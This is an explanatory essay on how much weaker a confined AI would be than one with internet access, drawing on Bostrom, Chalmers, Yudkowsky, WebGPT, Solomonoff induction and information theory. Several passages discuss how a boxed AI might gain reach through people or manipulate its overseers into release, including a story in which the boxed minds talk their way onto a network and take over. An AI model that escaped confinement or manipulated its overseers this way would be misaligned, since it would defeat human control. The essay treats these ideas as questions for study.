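# Would a confined AI be much weaker than an AI with internet access?

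## What confinement takes away

AI confinement, which older writing often calls "boxing", means running an AI system on computers that cannot exchange data with outside networks. People may still talk to a confined AI and give it files. A connected AI can read the live internet and act through it, for example by looking up this morning's news, sending an email or renting a server. Philosophers and computer scientists were discussing confinement a decade before today's language models, as a way to study or use a powerful AI without releasing it. Much of what they wrote concerns whether the AI could escape, which is a separate question from how much weaker confinement would make it.

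If confinement makes an AI much weaker, a developer who confines a system gives up much of its usefulness for safety, and a less careful rival can pull ahead. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises this concern but then casts doubt on it, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its makers' goals. If confinement makes little difference, the developer loses little usefulness, but the confined AI may be nearly as dangerous as a connected one. It would have most of the same knowledge and skill, so safety would depend on the barriers around it and on the people who talk to it.

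### Where a connection enters

Developers build a language model in stages, and a network can come in at some of them and not at others.

A model can absorb a large part of the internet's contents without ever connecting to the internet. In pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it saved web pages, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next piece of text well. The text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. On the forum LessWrong, tgb (2021), in *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, learned offline from a fixed data set, so during training it could do nothing except match the given text more or less well. One reply added that a model with so little input and output hardly needs a box.

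Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In mathematics or programming, the scores can come from a verifier, a program that reliably tells whether an answer is right. A proof checker can do this, and in games the rules can. In self-play, the system generates its own tasks or opponents and learns from the results. All of this can run without internet access. But a model learning web research needs something to practise on, and the live web is the obvious choice. OpenAI interrupted this kind of work in August 2026, when it paused research runs that could execute code or use internet-capable tools.

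Once people start using the model, its internal numbers normally stay fixed, but it can still work with new material it receives, such as a question, a file, or a page it has just fetched. A developer can replace the live web with a copy of web pages saved at some date, which the AI can read or search offline.

### Three different confined AIs

"A confined AI" can mean very different things because its connection can be cut at several points, and people often apply arguments about one version to another.

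- **An AI raised in isolation** has never received data about our world. It might grow up in a simulation, or start from nothing but its own program. If it receives nothing further after it starts, it is a closed system, a learning system that takes in no new information from outside.
- **An AI trained on a stored copy and then confined** has read the textbooks, the forums and the software manuals. It lacks whatever happened after its cutoff, whatever nobody wrote down, and any means of acting outside.
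- **An AI trained with live access and confined later** has also practised on the real web. It has learned how search engines respond and how websites break, and it keeps those skills after the connection goes.

One intermediate case is a vintage model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date, such as the end of an earlier century. It has information about our world, but only up to that date.

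Evidence about one kind of confinement may not apply to another. Proof that a brilliant reasoner could work out the laws of physics from a handful of observations would be important for an AI raised in isolation, but nearly irrelevant to one that has already read physics textbooks. Similarly, a present-day model that does well offline draws on a vast record of what people have learned by observation, so its success gives little reason to think that an AI raised in isolation would do well.

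A confined AI can also keep learning about the world if its operators bring it new files every week, but only slowly and at their discretion.

### What comes down the wire

Internet access bundles together recorded information, answers to interventions, and reach.

Recorded information is the easiest loss to picture and probably the easiest to replace. An AI could in principle work some of it out for itself. For example, with a computer and the right formula, it could calculate the thousandth digit of pi instead of looking it up online. But reasoning alone cannot derive contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, such as yesterday's election result or a password.

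Information theory gives a way to count what is missing. A bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one possibility among N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. An election between two evenly matched candidates leaves one bit to learn. If good polls already favour one of them, the result carries less than a bit on average, and here a well-read confined AI really can close part of the gap by thinking. A random password of eight characters, drawn from the 26 small letters, the 26 capitals and the ten digits, is one of 62⁸ possibilities, about 218 trillion, which comes to roughly 47.6 bits. No amount of intelligence reduces that number. (An AI could try passwords one after another, but only if it had something to try them on, and each "no" would then be information from outside.)

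A confined AI can get a great many contingent facts at once from a stored copy, but the copy contains no facts from after the date it was made and no answers to questions that nobody has asked.

An intervention changes something in the world to see what happens, rather than reading a record of it. A medical archive may show that people who take a certain vitamin are healthier, without showing whether the vitamin makes them healthier or whether healthy people buy vitamins. Giving the vitamin to a randomly chosen half of a group would settle the question. A connected AI can run small interventions all day, by sending a request to a server and watching the reply, or by writing to a chemist and paying for a test. A confined AI has the results of interventions that other people chose to run and write up, plus whatever its operators agree to try for it. Web search falls between the two, because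 the searcher picks the question but usually gets back a record.

Reach is what an AI can affect: computers, money, people and other agents. It can add to the other two, since money can pay for experiments and for rented computers that let the AI think more. But it belongs in a separate category because it mostly affects an AI's power, meaning what it can bring about, and has much less effect on its ability, meaning which tasks it can solve. An AI that loses its connection halfway through a proof can still finish the proof, but one that loses it halfway through a bank transfer can't complete the transfer, however well it understands banking.

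A confined AI always keeps some reach if people listen to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, make this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and its makers hope to get marvellous new technology through her. Alice will then have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, in effect acting as the AI's limbs. Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that some reach remains, but their example gives much less indication of how much. Alice works at human speed, sleeps, and can refuse a step, whereas a connected AI can send a thousand messages while she reads one.

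### From the leakproof world to the oracle

The early literature mostly pictured an AI raised in isolation. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating the first human-level and stronger AIs inside simulated worlds from which nothing could get out. He called this ideal the "leakproof singularity" (the singularity being a runaway growth of machine intelligence). Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is of no use to people unless they can observe it, and observing it lets information out. To have any hope of containing the AI, the designers would also have to stop information from getting in, because an AI that had read human texts could model human psychology and find a way to be released.

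Chalmers noticed that this arrangement would hold the AI back. The computers running the simulation limit the speed and capacity of everything inside it, and simulating a whole physical world in fine detail would take an enormous amount of processing. A design that needs less processing gives the world a simple physics and runs the AIs' minds outside it, as video games do with their characters. But an AI that examined its own body would then presumably find no brain there, and would have trouble improving it. Chalmers thought that self-improvement inside a virtual world might therefore be limited, but did not mind, because people could study the early systems at leisure, then allow a little communication, and connect them to the world only later. Chalmers also granted that many of the benefits of such systems may depend on access to things like the internet.

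Two years later, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a milder arrangement in *Thinking inside the box*: the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Its designers restrict its actions without limiting its knowledge, and Armstrong and colleagues still found considerable difficulties in controlling it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) went on to consider rationing information itself. John Danaher's account of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes the extreme case of an AI that receives information only through a teletype and may reply only "yes" or "no". (Such a reply carries at most one bit, so getting the password above out of the box would take at least 48 replies.) Bostrom also discussed "stunting" the AI by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. He saw that an AI stunted too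 much would be just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little might overcome its handicaps.

Bostrom doubted that restricting an AI to a narrow set of data would work as its designers intended. As IEET relates his argument, even data limited to peptide chemistry might contain circumstantial clues about other subjects, which a smart enough AI could follow up. The data might also bear on other fields in ways that people do not yet understand, and the AI might work out a great deal by reasoning alone. Bostrom offered these as reasons for uncertainty, with no estimate of how much an AI could learn about, say, banking from a peptide database.

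The dilemma also depends on the assumption that there is little room between stunting an AI too much and too little. *Superintelligence 13* asked readers whether it is easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount given that it will probably have many capabilities at different levels. One commenter proposed keeping an AI ignorant of computers, and guessed that if it escaped onto the internet and was moderately superintelligent, it would need several weeks to learn to hack. That number isn't based on a calculation, but it is useful to think of the gap in capability as a delay that ends some time after the AI gets access, rather than as a permanent defect.

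In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended an oracle as an emergency measure. If people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, he wrote, developers should build an oracle with constrained answers and no internet access instead of a general-purpose agent.

### The laboratories connect their models

Developers have connected models to the web rather than confining them. An early and well-documented example is OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of its current state, including the question and the text of the page, and issued one command: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage, or stop. After stopping, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

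GPT-3 could not do this without further training, because its pretraining had not taught it the commands. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations and a second model to predict the judgements. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

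Comparing the browsing models with GPT-3 working from memory gives a better measure of the gap. Nakano and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Browsing models of every size beat GPT-3 models of every size. The best browsing model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for the browsing models but not for GPT-3, which hints that internet access may help a more capable system more.

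This result is only suggestive, because the experiment changed several things at once. The browsing models had also been trained on human preferences, and their answers were selected from several attempts. People graded those answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automated metric. The test was also built around popular errors, which makes it hard for a model that has learned to imitate what people write. The researchers say the browsing models' reading comprehension and ability to compose an answer came largely from pretraining on offline text.

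WebGPT had live web access during training as well as in use, and Nakano and colleagues considered how this could go wrong. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and if it happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. They judged the actual risk very low because their model could only send queries and follow existing links, and was far too weak to get around those limits. (Following a link can still have side effects, such as logging a user out or deleting a file on some websites.) They wrote that more capable models should face a higher burden of proof before getting web access, "even at train time".

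Companies have since had a strong commercial incentive to connect their AIs to the internet. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the old expectation that laboratories would box their AIs "quaint", because an AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web makes more money. The same page states that AIs do not get internet access while training. That is a fair description of pretraining, but WebGPT, from 2021, did have web access during training.

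### How large people take the gap to be

Some people expect a confined AI to be much weaker. They think most useful work depends on trying things and seeing them fail, and on facts that are recent, local or unwritten, such as which machine in a factory is faulty or what a customer will pay. Without these, a cleverer AI would only make better guesses. The supplement's verdict that a fully sealed AI is "safe, but useless" doesn't support this view. It concerns an AI under a dozen metres of concrete with no channel to anyone, which would have no power over the outside world even if it could solve any problem.

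Others expect the loss to be small. A stored copy of the web holds more than any person could read in many lifetimes, and a strong enough reasoner could infer much of the rest from it, as Bostrom feared with the peptides. The strongest version of this view is that a superintelligence could work out basic physics from a few frames of video. The disagreement with the first camp is mainly about whether the missing information leaves traces in the data the AI has. A random password leaves none, but a company's unannounced product may leave many in job advertisements and patent filings.

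A third view is that the gap varies by task, because tasks differ in what they need from outside. If an AI can check its work inside the box, as it can with a proof checker, it can keep trying and improving there, and internet access should add little. At the other extreme, finding out whether a new drug harms people requires testing it in people. For many tasks in between, the gap depends on the details of the set-up. For example, confinement hardly limits an AI looking for a security flaw in a widely used program if it has a copy of the program to attack.

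## How much can be inferred from a little evidence

The idea that a superintelligence could work out physics from a few frames of video comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable about confinement in which the human race is in the position of the boxed AI. If he is right about how much a very capable mind can infer from little evidence, a confined AI could work out much of what it would have learned from the internet, so it would not be much weaker than a connected one.

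### A message in the stars

In the story's world, the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker. Once a second, one star somewhere in the galaxy becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the changes are evenly spaced only when seen from Earth. People record them as a string of bits.

The bits in the string fall into groups of 32, each group resembles the one before it, and the sequence roughly starts to repeat after 16,384 bits. A picture sent row by row would look like this, with 512 cells to a row and 32 bits to a cell. The stars stop after 256 rows, a total of 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half.

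Physicists and cryptographers then spend ten years studying that one picture and are left with two theories. One is that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that fit only what people have already seen, the researchers show bright students just the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224.

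The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory, because they fit small movements of the objects and look nothing like the automaton's next step. The third picture shows how the movements change, and physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He added that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He reasons that the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented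 the geometry of curved space before Einstein needed it, so a mind that had explored enough mathematics would have the theory ready to try.

The story's less often discussed ending complicates its moral. The senders are rather dim beings running our universe as a simulation. Humanity, which thinks vastly faster, persuades them to grant internet access and takes over within three of the aliens' days. The humans learn the aliens' psychology by talking to them and their network protocols by using the network. They also read the aliens' physics papers and get more out of the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. So even in the story, the humans get an outline of the physics from the pictures and learn most of the rest through conversation and the internet connection.

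One early reader of the story objected that its humans succeed because they can compare the pictures with their experience of their own world. An AI raised in isolation would have no such experience. The humans are closer to an AI that has read a stored record of one world and must then interpret a few pictures from another.

### Counting hypotheses in bits

The log₂ N rule for passwords also applies to theories, so 30 bits are enough to pick out one of a billion equally likely theories, and 40 to pick out one of a trillion. Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, a new bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he argues that this limit is extremely generous.

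An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. Suppose someone could write the fundamental laws of physics as a program of one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. If every program of that length were equally likely before seeing any evidence, 8,000 bits of well-chosen evidence would be enough to identify the right one. The webcam frame holds more than 900 times as many bits.

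Another reader asked how much difference inefficiency makes. Suppose one reasoner discards half of the remaining theories with each bit, while another discards only a quarter. The first needs 30 bits to narrow a billion theories down to one, and the second needs 72. So the second can match the first if it has about 2.4 times as much data. Human scientists, with centuries of data, may have compensated for inefficient reasoning in roughly this way.

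But a file can be much larger than the information in it. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and one video frame usually resembles the next, so most of the bits are redundant. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit and also a second, more relevant here, that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is entirely uncorrelated. The 7.4 million bits might determine the apple's colour and texture very precisely without showing how gravity acts on it.

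### The ideal predictor

Yudkowsky's benchmark is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. As data arrive, the predictor drops every program whose output doesn't match them and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

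Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor's errors add up to a finite total, however long the data run. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the result in this form. Let μ be the true source of the data, meaning the rule that fixes the probability of each next symbol, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of every possible symbol, square these differences and add them up. Then

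expected total over all steps ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K(μ).

The proof is short if the source involves no chance. The shortest correct program, of length K bits, starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ and keeps it, because its output always matches the data. The predictor therefore gives the whole true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. That probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that the predictor gave to each correct symbol. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of the terms −ln p is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the total probability the predictor placed on wrong symbols is also at most K ln 2. For a source that a one-kilobyte program can generate, this total is at most about 5,500, however long the sequence runs.

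The guarantee is remarkable, but it gives limited support to the claim about the apple. It bounds the total error but not when the errors happen. It also covers only prediction, so two different theories that predict the same frames can both keep some of the weight indefinitely. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and that program has to specify the apple, the room and the camera as well as the laws of physics.

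Chernov and colleagues sharpened the bound for a predictor that has already seen some data x. The bound on its future errors then depends mainly on K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program for the source when x is available as an input. (The exact bound adds a small term for the length of x, and a constant.) Their example is a source that repeats the same random-looking image of 512 by 512 pixels. Solomonoff's original bound allows for about 6.3 million errors, the number of bits in the image. A person who has seen the image once or twice expects to see it again, and the sharper bound likewise allows for few errors after one showing, because almost nothing is left to specify. For a confined AI, x is everything in the box, and the AI still has to learn whatever x leaves unspecified.

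No real machine can implement Solomonoff's predictor, because its weighted vote over infinitely many programs is incomputable. Some programs run forever, and there is no general way to determine which of those still running will eventually print the right data. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that a computer can approach the correct value from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no way to know how close it is. Even a limited search can't check every program. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even a one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits. A real AI would need good ideas about where to look, as physicists do.

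A subtler problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes the usual answer, that switching between two natural programming languages changes every length by no more than the size of a short translating program. This hardly matters with a lot of data, but the starting weights can have a large effect when there is little data, as with three frames. If general relativity is 100 bits longer than Newton's theory in one language and 100 bits shorter in another, the starting odds between them change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, and the frames of the apple would have to contain enough evidence to make up for it.

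### Three frames of a falling apple

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examines the claim and grants that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal. One image rules out every world that could not have produced it. If the apple has turned slightly in a second image, the AI might notice that the pattern on the red patch has shifted more near the middle than at the edges, and that details have vanished on one side and appeared on the other. That would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that its speed is changing.

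The AI learns less from each successive frame, and by the twenty-first it learns almost nothing new.

The fall itself reveals little. A camera taking 30 frames a second records the apple's height in three consecutive frames as y₁, y₂ and y₃. Under constant acceleration g, the second difference y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ has the size g/30², which is 9.8/900 metres, or about 1.1 centimetres. This gives one estimate of g but no way to check it, because a starting height, a starting speed and an acceleration can fit any three heights exactly. The AI would need a fourth frame just to test whether the acceleration is constant.

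Suppose that each pixel covers a millimetre and the AI can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel. The second difference is then about 11 pixels, with an error of about a quarter of a pixel, so the AI knows g to within 2 or 3 per cent. Narrowing a quantity down to one part in 40 or so supplies between five and six bits. Out of some 22 million bits in three frames, that is what the apple's acceleration contributes to a theory of gravity. (The AI would also have g only in pixels per frame squared, since nothing tells it how long a metre or a second is.)

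Many laws fit those five or six bits equally well. titotal lists several: the camera may be aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground may exert a constant force on everything, or objects may respond to some unseen property similar to electric charge. Perhaps things speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. His inverse-square law would show up as a weakening of gravity with height, but near the ground gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million per metre.

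A second apple would, if anything, mislead the AI, because the two would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. That looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, titotal puts the mutual pull at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for this distance is ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the air.

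General relativity would be much harder to infer. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are roughly one part in a billion, which changes the 1.1 centimetres by around a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. Even a perfect camera would not help much, because at a fixed height the main effect looks the same as a slightly different value of g, and the AI does not know g beforehand. The evidence that persuaded physicists came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit drifts away from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and starlight that grazes the sun bends by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

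titotal also played a trick on readers. The post invites them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and to think how a superintelligence might get from these to general relativity. Both pictures are computer graphics, and the software behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

### Simplicity and prior knowledge

Commenters disagreed, mostly by arguing that the AI would have more evidence than the motion of the apple. One suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as people find flat space. General relativity's central equation fits on one line. Newton's theory looks shorter partly because people take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to define it. The commenter also distinguished the length of a law's statement from the difficulty of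 simulating the law, and Solomonoff's weights depend only on the length.

titotal replied that the one-line equation becomes very long once someone writes out what its symbols stand for. Einstein's theory was the natural next step for Einstein because he already had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and strong evidence about the speed of light. An AI with three pictures has neither. The commenter agreed that general relativity is much more natural to someone who already accepts special relativity, and added that he was not defending the three-frame claim itself.

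I think titotal has the better of this exchange, 

since the frames can't tell either theory apart from a uniform downward acceleration, which is shorter than both.

A stronger reply was that a purely Newtonian world might contain no apples, because apples depend on chemistry and chemistry depends on quantum physics, so seeing an apple is itself evidence about the laws of physics. On this view, an ideal predictor has to account for the whole image, and it might favor a short set of laws that eventually produces apples, cameras and people over a long program that only draws an apple. titotal answered that someone can use computer graphics to make an apple appear on a screen without any of that physics. The reply was that whoever drew the apple had probably seen one, so even a fake contains some information about the real world.

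The argument from apples to physics may well work for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. But it would be of little use to a real machine, which would have to work out what kinds of things each candidate set of laws eventually produces. Physicists can't derive an apple from quantum theory, even though they know which theory to start with.

Others suggested that an AI could learn from the light in the picture. Shadows show where the light comes from, and the coloured fringes that a lens produces show that light in the three colour channels bends by different amounts. An AI might then guess at the spectrum of sunlight, whose shape was one of the clues that led people to quantum theory. titotal objected that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. A sceptical commenter added that people who propose such inferences can pick the promising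 clue out of millions because they learned the answer at school.

Commenters also disagreed about whether images contain enough information to infer the laws of physics. One guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte of code, while images supply megabytes of data. Another replied that a hypothesis must also contain "bridge rules", which connect the laws to what the AI sees. These would specify, for example, that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. Bridge rules may take far more bits than the laws, in which case the AI could choose a theory with worse physics and simpler bridge rules.

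### Laws and contingent facts

The bridge rules illustrate a distinction between fundamental laws and contingent facts that settles much of the dispute. Fundamental laws are short, and every falling object and ray of light obeys them, so an AI that misses a clue in one place can find it in another. Contingent facts take a lot of information to state in total, and any given one may leave no trace in the box. The human genome, for instance, has about three billion letters, so storing it uncompressed at two bits per letter takes about six billion bits. The laws of physics allow that genome and countless others, so an AI that knew the laws perfectly still couldn't deduce from them which one people have.

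A 2022 contest on LessWrong tested the favourable case. The organiser published a file of unexplained binary data, presented as a message from aliens, and gave readers two weeks to find out what had produced it; they took two days. The organiser explains in *alien message contest solution* that the file recorded a long queue of numbers. A short program repeatedly took two numbers, x and y, from the front of the queue and added three new ones to the back: xy + 1, x − y and y − x. If a number's absolute value exceeded 2, the program halved it instead.

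The solvers recovered this rule exactly, even though each number was far away in the file from the numbers it came from. The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but conceded that the puzzle was too easy. The rule was short, and the file contained every step of the process instead of a few measurements from a larger system. The solvers also had a good deal of relevant background knowledge, and one recognised the file's standard computer format for decimal numbers. The organiser noted that a cryptographic random-number generator would have made the task nearly impossible, although such a generator can be a short program too.

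A random 128-bit key is an extreme case of a contingent fact, with 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. As with the random password, an AI can't narrow these down by thinking if its box contains no trace of the key, because computation can't add information that its inputs lack (the data processing inequality). Even a stored copy of the entire web wouldn't help, but the AI could learn the whole key from a short message sent by someone who knows it.

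Now suppose the box also contains a long English letter that someone encrypted with the key. The box then holds enough information to determine the key, because almost certainly only one key turns the file into readable English. Solomonoff's predictor would find the key. A machine trying a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average, unless it discovered a weakness in the cipher. A confined AI can therefore lack a fact either because the box doesn't contain the information or because the AI can't extract it, and more intelligence can help only in the second case.

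Most contingent facts are easier to infer than a random key. Readers of Yudkowsky's story argued about whether an AI could deduce its makers' psychology from a video of a falling rock. One thought it couldn't, because many different species could equally well have filmed the same rock. Another replied that the video is probably at least slightly correlated with the makers' psychology, since they chose what to film and their world's physics limits what kind of minds they could have. But the second reader agreed that the AI would need more direct evidence, such as answers to questions, before it knew enough to manipulate anyone.

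### Clues inside the machine

An AI without any files could still examine itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a sufficiently superior mind "might be able to learn much" by introspection, from the design choices in its source code and the physical characteristics of its circuitry. He suggests in a note that the AI could measure the capacity of its data channels, how long it takes to reach different parts of its memory, and how often bits flip at random.

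Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could perhaps deduce much about the world from hardly any evidence. It would start from the fact that it exists and a preference for simple worlds, for which he proposes a computable approximation of Solomonoff's weights. It could then imagine what planets, intelligent life and societies would arise under different laws of physics, and even how those societies might try to control an AI.

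The argument is hedged with "might" and "perhaps" at each step, and the conclusion is only that it would be imprudent to make ignorance the main check on a superintelligence. That follows even if the deductions are unlikely to succeed, because a safety measure has to hold in the bad cases. It does not follow that a confined AI would probably know what it needs to know. Memory timings might reveal roughly how advanced the makers' chip factories are, but it is hard to see how they could reveal the makers' names or what the makers plan to do next week.

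Bostrom also allows that keys may be less random than they look. Traces of a random number might survive in the device that generated it or in the brain of somebody who saw it, and a superintelligence might guess the seed of a number that only appears random. But if the device and the person are outside the box, a confined AI can't inspect either.

### The part of the argument that survives

Taken literally, the claim about the third frame is nearly trivial, because a reasoner that considers every program is already considering general relativity before it sees the first frame. The stronger claim, that the apple would give the theory substantial support, is wrong because the relevant difference is far too small for the camera to record and simpler laws fit the same frames. An ideal predictor might still reach the theory indirectly, through chemistry and the origin of apples, but nobody has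 shown that a physically possible machine could do so.

Yudkowsky's broader point, that people use evidence very inefficiently, is much more plausible. The story's physicists succeed with a few million bits and decades of thought, and an AI with a stored copy of the scientific literature would have vastly more data and background knowledge. It wouldn't need to rediscover relativity, because the literature already explains it. It might find regularities in published measurements that people have overlooked, if the measurements are accurate enough to distinguish the right law from its rivals. How many such regularities remain is an empirical question, and one way to study it is with models trained only on old text.

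A confined AI is therefore strong on general laws but weak on contingent facts. In the terms of Chernov and colleagues, it still has to learn the shortest description of the outside world given everything in the box. Any missing laws might add a few thousand bits to that description. The contingent facts add far more, and their share grows every day that the AI stays confined.

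## What a closed system can learn from its own computation

A closed system can learn more about what its contents imply, even though computation can't add to its information about the outside world. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, with no data except the rules. But no amount of thought will reveal a random password that has left no trace inside the box. The data processing inequality is the general form of this limit.

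### What the inequality rules out

Let W be some fact about the world, such as who won yesterday's election. Let D be all the data in the box, and let O be anything the AI computes from them. The mutual information I(W;D) is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces the uncertainty about W, on average. The data processing inequality is

I(W;O) ≤ I(W;D).

Suppose two candidates were equally likely to win an election, so a confined AI that doesn't know the result lacks one bit of information. Its only evidence is a poll of a kind that correctly predicts the winner 80% of the time. After reading the poll, it still lacks −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits, so the poll supplies about 0.28. The AI may reanalyse the poll, simulate a million elections, or write a thousand essays about the campaign and train on them, but its output will contain at most 0.28 bits about who won. That output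 can depend on the winner only through the poll, because everything else in it comes from the AI's own choices and random numbers, which are unrelated to who won.

But this is only an upper limit, and an AI may start far below it. A model that misreads polls might extract 0.1 bits at first and the full 0.28 after some practice. The inequality also treats everything that follows logically from the data as already known, however long it would take to work out. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about it and the mutual information is zero. But nobody knows the answer, and a machine that found it would have learned something.

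### The rules of chess and the play they imply

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what such a machine would learn. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program called minimax would play perfectly by following every legal continuation to the end of the game and working backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. But chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a machine that examined a trillion a second would need more than 10²⁴ years.

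AlphaZero's network contains tens of millions of numbers, which encode what it has learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By the standard measures, these numbers hold hardly any information, because a short program (the rules plus the training method) generates them. Finzi and colleagues think these measures go wrong by assuming an observer with unlimited computing time.

Their own measure is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Take a source of data X and a time limit T, and consider every program P that can assign a probability to any possible data set within the limit. Give each program the score

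|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, which is small if the program predicts the data well. The epiplexity of X is the length of the program with the lowest score. The rest of that score is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information in the data that stays unpredictable within the time limit.

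A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than guessing. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 forever has very little of either.

The time limit matters most for data that only look random. Suppose a secure random-number generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, and would find only 128 bits of information in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer restricted to polynomial time, which covers practically all usable methods, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. So computation can increase the amount of information for such an observer, but here the increase is all noise.

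To see when computation produces structure instead, the researchers trained language models on elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule. Given a row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. Roughly, data have high epiplexity if a model's predictions keep improving for a long time as it trains on them. The researchers estimated epiplexity from how training progressed on 100 million tokens (the small units into which a language model's data are divided).

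Rules of the same length gave very different results:

- **Rule 15** produces a periodic pattern. The models learned it almost at once, so both epiplexity and entropy stayed low.
- **Rule 30** defeated the models completely. They made no progress, which means maximum entropy and no epiplexity.
- **Rule 54** produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The models improved slowly and kept improving with more computing power, and the epiplexity was high.

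Rule 54 creates "gliders", shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model without enough computing power to work through every step can learn to track the gliders instead. In another experiment, with 64 steps, models that predicted the final row directly acquired more of this knowledge as their computing power grew. Above a certain level of computing power, models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped. They had probably learned the simple rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. Similarly, in chess, a player with unlimited computing power needs only minimax, while real players need a large stock of knowledge that follows from the rules but isn't stated in them.

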